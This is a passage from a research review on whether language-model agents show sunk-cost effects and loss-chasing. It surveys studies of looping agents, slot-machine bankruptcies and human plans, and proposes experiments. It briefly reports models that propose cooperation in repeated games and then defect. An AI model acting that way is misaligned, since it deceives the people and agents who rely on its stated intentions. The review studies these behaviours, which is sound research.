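A user's wrong guess had a similar effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, lowering its accuracy by 42 points, mainly because its searches returned evidence against the guess much less often. Telling the agents to look for such evidence raised Sol's accuracy by 40 points but lowered MiniMax M2.5's by 10.5. These effects concern how agents gather information, whereas a test of the dynamic-choice argument should give the agent all the relevant information at the start.

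### Persistence on long tasks

Agents also persist with failing approaches when nobody has planted a history. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) study loops, in which an agent repeats a tool call with the same inputs and gets the same result. One agent, built on the model Qwen3-8B, kept searching a grid for the next unvisited server without marking the one it had just found as visited, so each search returned the same server.

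This agent looped in 29.0 per cent of tasks when its full history stayed in the context, and in 57.3 per cent when the software summarised older turns. To find out why, Chen and colleagues took 300 partial histories and sampled the next action with and without the record of the latest call. The agent immediately repeated the call in 3.3 per cent of samples with the record and 48.8 per cent without it, so much of the repetition came from forgetting. A sunk-cost effect would have made repetition less common without the record, since an agent should be less attached to past effort it has no record of.

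Forgetting does not fully explain the loops, because in a quarter of the summarised runs the agent repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in its context. Even when the summaries explicitly listed past actions, the agent looped in 52 to 63 per cent of runs. Chen and colleagues then trained the agent to prefer the action that had eventually got it out of each loop. This reduced the loop rate from 57.3 to 6.1 per cent and left the success rate about the same.

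Larger models also repeat failed actions. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found that 13 included repeated invalid actions despite explicit negative feedback. *TIDE* (2026) reports frequent loops in most of the agents it tested and associates the loops with overconfidence. An overconfident agent overestimates its chance of success, so it can persist with a failing approach even if it gives no weight to what it has already spent.

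Long failed runs are weaker evidence, because harder problems take longer and fail more often. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) cites research in which coding agents' failed runs were longer than their successful ones, even though the agent had already found the file to change in 72 to 81 per cent of the failures. That suggests wasted effort, but *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared runs under controlled conditions and found that task difficulty confounds the relation between length and failure.

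Models may also learn persistence from training. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares models trained on example runs of different lengths. On one task, a model trained on longer runs succeeded in three of eight attempts and took 23.1 steps on average, while a model trained on shorter runs succeeded in five of eight and took 13.0. Eight attempts are too few to establish a difference in success. On another task, the model trained on longer runs often wrote a working program and then broke it while correcting a minor formatting problem. But the same persistence helped on tasks where the agent had to recover from errors.

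An agent may also repeat a choice that has succeeded. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), people and five models repeatedly chose which of six potions to try to brew. People gradually explored the options, while most models either kept using a single solution they had found or performed surprisingly poorly. An agent that repeats a success may be exploring too little, but it has no loss to recover.

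Removing old results from an agent's context gives a rough test of whether visible effort prolongs a run. Lindenbauer and colleagues gave agents software problems and replaced results more than ten turns old with a short placeholder. They kept the agents' own reasoning and actions, so the agents could still see how much they had done. Average run length fell from 50 turns to 44 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, barely changed with Qwen3-Coder, and rose by 13 per cent with Qwen3-32B. If visible effort alone kept agents working, runs should have become longer with all three models.

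Summaries lengthened Gemini's runs to 52 turns and Qwen3-Coder's by 15 per cent, but Qwen3-Coder solved few additional problems. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to stop. If so, the longer runs would result from missing evidence rather than a sunk-cost effect.

### Past losses and closed branches

Even a clear sunk-cost effect would not show that a model violates the premise needed for the independence axiom. The premise requires an agent to ignore closed branches, but not its past gains and losses. An agent with a penalty for quitting can satisfy independence if "quit after spending 1,000" counts as a different outcome from "quit after spending nothing". Its choices depend on what it has spent, but not on prizes it can no longer win. By contrast, a different prize on a closed branch can change the choice of the resolute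 agent with the weights from the first section, but a fee it has paid in every case cannot, because the fee lowers all its prospects equally.

A test of the premise can use matched histories like those of Xiao and Yu. In every version of the two-stage game, the agent holds 1,000 and faces the same odds when it chooses between the 3,000 and the gamble.

| What the agent reads about the past | What a difference from the first version measures |
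|---|---|
| It started with 1,000, and the game could have ended with a prize of 0 | (baseline) |
| It started with 1,000, and the game could have ended with a prize of 50,000 | response to the closed branch |
| As in the first version, but another player's game had a prize of 50,000 | response to a large number in the text |
| It started with 1,500 and paid 500 to enter, and the game could have ended with a prize of 0 | response to past spending |

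The third version is needed because a model may respond to a large number wherever it appears. The second version must change choices more than the third does to count as evidence that the model responds to the closed branch. The experimenter should draw the missed prize at random and tell the model so, because a generous prize might otherwise suggest that the remaining gamble is better than described. The descriptions should have the same length and order, and half the trials should list the gamble first.

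The direction of any change between the two versions can also help distinguish a resolute agent from one that carries a CVaR target. If the resolute agent gives a 0.75 chance a weight of 0.65, it gambles when the missed prize is 0 and takes the 3,000 when the missed prize is 50,000. The agent with a CVaR target at α = 0.9 does the opposite. An agent that satisfies the premise makes the same choice in both versions, whatever its attitude to risk.

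If the model gambles about half the time, the test needs about 390 trials of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of 10 percentage points. With 160 trials of each, the smallest change it could detect equally reliably would be about 16 points. If the model almost always makes the same choice, the test needs different amounts, such as 3,750 instead of 4,000, to bring the options closer together.

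Planted histories make it easy to keep the versions alike, but they don't work with every model. Xiao and Yu could not run their planted-history experiment on Claude Fable 5 because its safety layer filtered out fabricated tool records. An experimenter can instead let such a model play the first stage itself. Three quarters of the games will end there, but the remaining runs are still comparable because chance alone decides which games continue.

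The software around the model also affects the result. If it deletes the first stage from the context before the agent chooses, the agent cannot respond to the missed prize and passes the test automatically, as a Q-learner does. If it replaces the first stage with a summary, the summary may include the 50,000 but omit that the prize was drawn at random. The agent might then fail only because the summary left out the reason to ignore the prize.

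## Language-model agents in repeated gambles

In a repeated gamble, a model places its own bets, sees each result and decides whether to continue. This lets an experimenter observe how the model responds to losses it chose to risk, rather than to spending described in a prompt. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models this way with a simulated slot machine.

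Each game started with $100, and in every round the model could bet or stop. A bet won with probability 0.3 and paid three times the stake, so each dollar staked returned 90 cents on average, and stopping at once gave the highest expected final amount. In half of the games every bet was $10. In the other half the model chose its own bet, from $5 to $100. The prompt listed all earlier rounds and the length of any current losing streak. It could also include up to five extra sentences: an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximise reward, a hint at a hidden pattern, the payout, and the chance of winning. For each type of bet, each model played 50 games with each of the 32 combinations of these sentences, or 1,600 games.

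| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt with own bets | Average rounds with $10 bets | Average rounds with own bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.1 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 |

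A player who bets $10 at a time needs at least ten rounds to lose $100, and every model averaged fewer than ten. This partly explains why bankruptcy rates were low with $10 bets.

### Bets after wins and losses

Gamblers chase losses when they take larger risks to win back what they have lost. To measure this, Lee and colleagues expressed each bet as a share of the model's balance. When models chose their own bets, this share rose by an average of 58 per cent after a loss and 28 per cent after a win. When bets were fixed at $10, it rose by 10 per cent after a loss and could not rise after a win.

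These averages overstate how strongly the models reacted, because the calculation counts every fall in the share as zero. A model that bet either 10 or 20 per cent of its balance at random would show an average rise of 25 per cent, whether it had just won or lost. The share also rises when the balance shrinks and the bet stays the same. A model that always bet $20 would show a 25 per cent rise after losing the first round and none after winning it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this second effect and treat the measure as one of exposure to risk, not proof that the bets grew. The models' written reasoning is separate evidence of loss chasing. In five of the six models, the reasoning for decisions after a loss mentioned recovering money 5 to 18 percentage points more often when the model chose its own bets.

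### The freedom to change the bet

Agents that choose their own bets can also bet more, so Lee and colleagues ran a version in which both groups had the same maximum bet. One group had to bet the maximum every time it bet, and the other could bet any amount up to it. Across three models and four maximums, the second group still went bankrupt more often, by 7 to 45 percentage points on average. This was partly because models forced to make large bets often declined to play. But with a $70 maximum, Gemini 2.5 Flash played every game, and it went bankrupt in 20 per cent of games when it had to bet the maximum and 62 per cent when it could bet less.

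A further experiment with Llama 3.1 separated the effect of choosing a bet from the effect of being able to change it. The model went bankrupt in 2 per cent of games when the software set the bet at $70, in 5 per cent when the model picked one bet of up to $70 and had to keep it, and in 85 per cent when it could pick a new bet every round. Lee and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from choosing a bet after a loss.

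This does not necessarily mean that a loss changes Llama's preferences. A player who loses a $70 bet has $30 left, and in this version the software stakes all of it if the player continues. Llama bet again after its first loss in only 18 per cent of these games, compared with all of the games in which it could revise its bet. In the main experiment, however, it bet again in 94 per cent of games with fixed $10 bets. Llama seems willing to continue after a loss whenever the next bet is small, and in a game that loses money on average, enough small bets will also bankrupt it.

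### Preferences, beliefs or instructions

Models might keep playing because they misjudge the odds. When the prompt stated both the payout and the chance of winning, bankruptcy was 5 to 8 percentage points lower than with other prompts that had the same number of extra sentences. Even with the odds stated, bankruptcy was 20 per cent with two extra sentences and 42 per cent with four. The models may not have calculated the expected value from these numbers, so Lee and colleagues also told them that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once maximises expected value. With a $70 maximum and freely chosen bets, this lowered bankruptcy from 32 to 2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 15 to 0 for Gemma 2 and from 82 to 47 for Llama 3.1. Ignorance of the expected loss may explain much of Gemini's and Gemma's behaviour, although the added statement also hints at what the experimenter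 wants. Llama's remaining bankruptcies need another explanation, which could be a stable preference for risk.

In a second game, models chose between stopping and three gambles with the same average loss but different spreads. Telling them to set a target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19 to 36 per cent, while telling them to maximise their reward made almost no difference. Most of the increase came from the four proprietary models.

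An agent that obeys such an instruction can appear to chase losses even though its preferences never change. Suppose it has $100, wants only to reach $150, and has two rounds of the slot machine left. It bets $25, because a win would bring it to $150. If it loses, it has $75 and bets $38, the smallest whole-dollar amount that can still reach the target. This plan succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and no plan does better. The agent raises its bet after a loss while maximising the expected value of a fixed utility function, so it satisfies independence.

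But an agent with a fixed target would not raise the target itself. By a strict count, models told to set a target raised it during play in 25 to 37 per cent of games, even though the prompt showed them their previous one. This is closer to a change of plan, but a target does not specify what the agent will do after every possible result, and a model told to set one may take the instruction to apply again each round. The experiments therefore give good evidence that obedience to the prompt and wrong conclusions about the odds contribute to the betting, but they do not establish that preferences change during play.

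### Signals inside the model

Lee and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 during each decision. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. After they removed the effects of balance and round number, 200 features explained 17 per cent of the variation in how aggressively Gemma bet on the slot machine, and 11 per cent for Llama.

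Strengthening the activity pattern that best predicted aggressive betting did not change the bets. The researchers then built a different pattern by subtracting average activity in cautious rounds from average activity in bold ones. Adding this pattern raised both models' bets, and removing it lowered them by 4 to 5 per cent of the balance. In Gemma, the effect was stronger when the prompt told the model to set a target.

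This experiment identifies a pattern that helps set the bet, but the pattern could represent a liking for risk, a belief that a win is likely or a reading of the instructions. To help distinguish these, a researcher could add the pattern and ask the model to estimate its chance of winning. If the estimate rose with the bet, the pattern would probably affect beliefs too.

### Games in which betting pays

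A model that bets heavily whatever the odds will do badly on this slot machine but well in a game that favours the player. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, tested five other models on tasks that favour the player. In one of these, the Cambridge Gambling Task, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, each red or blue. The player sees how many boxes there are of each colour, guesses the colour of the box with the coin and decides how much to bet.

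The models almost always guessed the more common colour. People bet about 25 per cent when the boxes were split six to four and much more when the split was more uneven. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90 per cent whatever the split and had the highest scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bet more than 60 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually bet less than 30 per cent and scored below the human participants.

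If a correct guess wins the amount bet and a wrong one loses it, a player who maximises expected wealth should bet everything at every split, so rigid betting is close to optimal. But a player who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth should bet 20 per cent at six to four and 80 per cent at nine to one, which is nearer to what people did. The high scores therefore depend on using total winnings as the standard and do not show that the models would stop when the odds were against them.

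In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks with unknown payoffs. Two of the decks produce a net loss in the long run. All five models learned to favour the better decks, and did so more reliably than people. This is stronger evidence that models can learn from losses. However, good decks were always available, so the task did not test whether a model could stop gambling.

### Later studies of sequential risk

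*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) records models' beliefs and decisions separately. A model receives a series of observations, states how risky the situation is, and then decides what to do. In repeated trials under the same conditions, most models gave similar risk estimates and then made similar decisions. The slot-machine experiment did not ask models in every round how likely they thought they were to win. Asking this before each decision could show whether losses change a model's estimate of the odds or what it does at a given estimate.

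Reasoning may also help. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds that models trained to reason choose more consistently than conversational ones, and that the choices of leading reasoning models change little when they must infer the odds from 20 or 100 samples. But newer models aren't always more cautious about losses. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) had four generations of OpenAI models choose between a certain loss and a gamble that might avoid it. GPT-4.1 gambled most often, followed by GPT-4o and GPT-4. These were single choices, so they don't show how a model responds to its own earlier losses.

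All six models that Lee and colleagues tested were old by October 2026, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with the leading models of that autumn.

### How people depart from their plans

Testing whether an agent abandons its plan after a loss requires knowing the plan. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2025) recorded both plans and actions for the same gamble. The figures come from the 2023 working-paper version. Participants could bet 50 cents on a fair coin toss for up to 26 rounds and stop whenever they liked. One group of 99 decided after each result whether to continue. Another 99 first set a gain limit and a loss limit, and the software stopped the game when they reached either limit.

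The people who set limits and entered the game planned, on average, to stop after gaining about $8 or losing about $4.20. In 84 per cent of these plans, the gain limit was larger than the loss limit. By contrast, people who decided as they went were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first round than after winning it.

Heimer and colleagues explain the reversal with prospect theory. Suppose there are two rounds, each of which wins or loses G. A plan to stop after a loss and continue after a win gives a one-in-four chance of winning 2G, which appeals to someone who overweights small probabilities. After a win, the chance of 2G is one half, so it no longer gets as much extra weight, and the person keeps the G. After a loss, many people would rather risk losing 2G than accept a certain loss of G. The first part of this explanation, about probability weighting,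 also applies to the rank-dependent agent in the two-stage example.

The share of participants who entered the game was 13 percentage points higher when the limits were binding, which suggests that some expected to depart from their plans. Others may have trusted their plans too much. In a follow-up where people could override their limits, they were just as willing to enter, but 81 per cent of those who reached a limit went past it.

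Heimer and colleagues also cite a 1998 experiment by Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden on the kind of choice in the two-stage example. It tested four principles separately, and people violated only the principle that a choice should be the same whether made before or after the first chance event. This suggests that the failing premise is dynamic consistency, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's results suggested that it was reduction.

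### A test of plans against conduct

No published experiment seems to compare a language model's stated plan for a repeated gamble with its later choices. One could adapt the coin-toss game to make this comparison, stating the odds and not telling the model to set a target or maximise anything.

| Version | What the model does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Binding plan | Sets a gain limit and a loss limit, which the software enforces | Find the plan it prefers at the start |
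| Round by round | Decides after each result whether to continue | Observe its conduct without a plan |
| Visible plan | Sets limits, then decides after each result with the limits still in its context | Measure the effect of a written plan |
| Assigned plan | Follows limits that the experimenter chose | Measure mistakes in carrying out a plan |
| Forecast | Predicts whether it would continue after a first win and after a first loss | Measure its foresight |

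The direct test of dynamic consistency compares the first two versions, planned and played. In each, the experimenter subtracts the share of games that continue after a first-round win from the share that continue after a first-round loss. For a dynamically consistent model, the difference should be the same in both versions. People plan to continue more often after a win than after a loss, but do the opposite when they play. With about 200 games in each of the four groups (planned or played, first round won or lost), the test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20-point gap between the two differences.

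Heimer and colleagues used separate groups in their main experiment because stating a plan can influence later choices. A language model cannot remember a plan once the software deletes it from the context, so an experimenter can use the same model in every version of the experiment.

A fair gamble is useful because every stopping rule has the same expected value, so the model's plan should reflect its attitude to risk. But a model that cares only about expected amounts is indifferent between all plans, so trivial features of the prompt may decide its answers. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test with a slightly favourable gamble, where such a model should plan to continue and then do so.

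Testers need the assigned plan because models can fail to carry out a strategy even when they have no reason to abandon it. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) gave models a probability for each of two actions and asked them to make ten choices in a row. When the probabilities were equal and the models could see their earlier choices, most alternated between the two actions. When the probabilities were unequal, most rarely chose the less likely action. A Claude Haiku model chose it 5 times in 960 decisions, when following the instructions would have produced about 166. Stopping at a limit should be easier because it requires no randomness, but testers still need to know how often models fail to do it.

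A model's written intention may also have little effect on what it does. *From Apology to Action* (2026) gives examples from repeated games in which a model proposes cooperation and then defects. The examples are selected, so they don't show how often this happens. A promise to another player may also be a tactic, whereas a model in the coin-toss game has nobody to mislead about its limits.

### Whether models predict their own choices

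Unless the test asks a model to forecast its own choices, it could show that the model departs from its plan but not whether the model expects to. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. For each model, they trained a second one to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it used information the records did not contain. When they changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed accordingly.

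These models had special training in prediction. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier test by Laine and others in which several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, predicted their own outputs fairly well. But when two decision rules applied equally well to a situation, models were only slightly better than chance at predicting which one they would use. Predicting which rule they would use is closer to predicting a choice after a loss, when either stopping or continuing may seem reasonable.

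A model may also have little basis for predicting its choice until it has reasoned about it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measured the probabilities of four actions at successive points in agents' reasoning. Before the reasoning began, the action an agent would eventually take had an average probability of 0.34, compared with 0.25 if all four had been equally likely. The preferred action then changed six times on average before the agent settled on one. A forecast made without reasoning could therefore be wrong even if the agent would make the same choice every time it reasoned.

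*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a task in which a model gives its immediate answer to an ethical dilemma, predicts what it would conclude after reasoning step by step, and then does the reasoning. An experimenter could apply the same three steps to the model's choice after a first loss in the coin-toss game.

An agent with access to its own program can also forecast its choices by querying copies of itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models mostly failed to estimate what they would have decided in a different situation. It proposes letting the model send that situation to a copy of itself and read the answer. An agent could likewise ask copies what they would do after losing the first round, and so foresee its choices as a sophisticated chooser does, even if it was poor at introspection.

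Knowing what will happen may not be enough to change what an agent does. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), models manage a simulated company's purchases for a quarter, and customers order less after shortages. Across 323 runs by nine recent models, the model wrote in 21 per cent of runs that its own shortages had caused orders to fall, but it protected all its customers within three days in only 4 per cent. The deadline was strict, and the models had written a diagnosis rather than a plan, so the gap is not direct evidence of dynamic inconsistency, but it suggests that testers should score an agent's forecasts and its responses to them separately.

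The fee a model would pay for a binding loss limit would measure how it responds to predicting that it will break its own limit. A model that predicts it will continue past its limit, but would prefer to stop there, has a reason to pay for enforcement. But much human writing about gambling recommends enforced limits, so a model might pay just because the advice is familiar. Payment would be good evidence of foresight only if models that correctly predicted they would break their limits paid more often than models that correctly predicted they would keep them.
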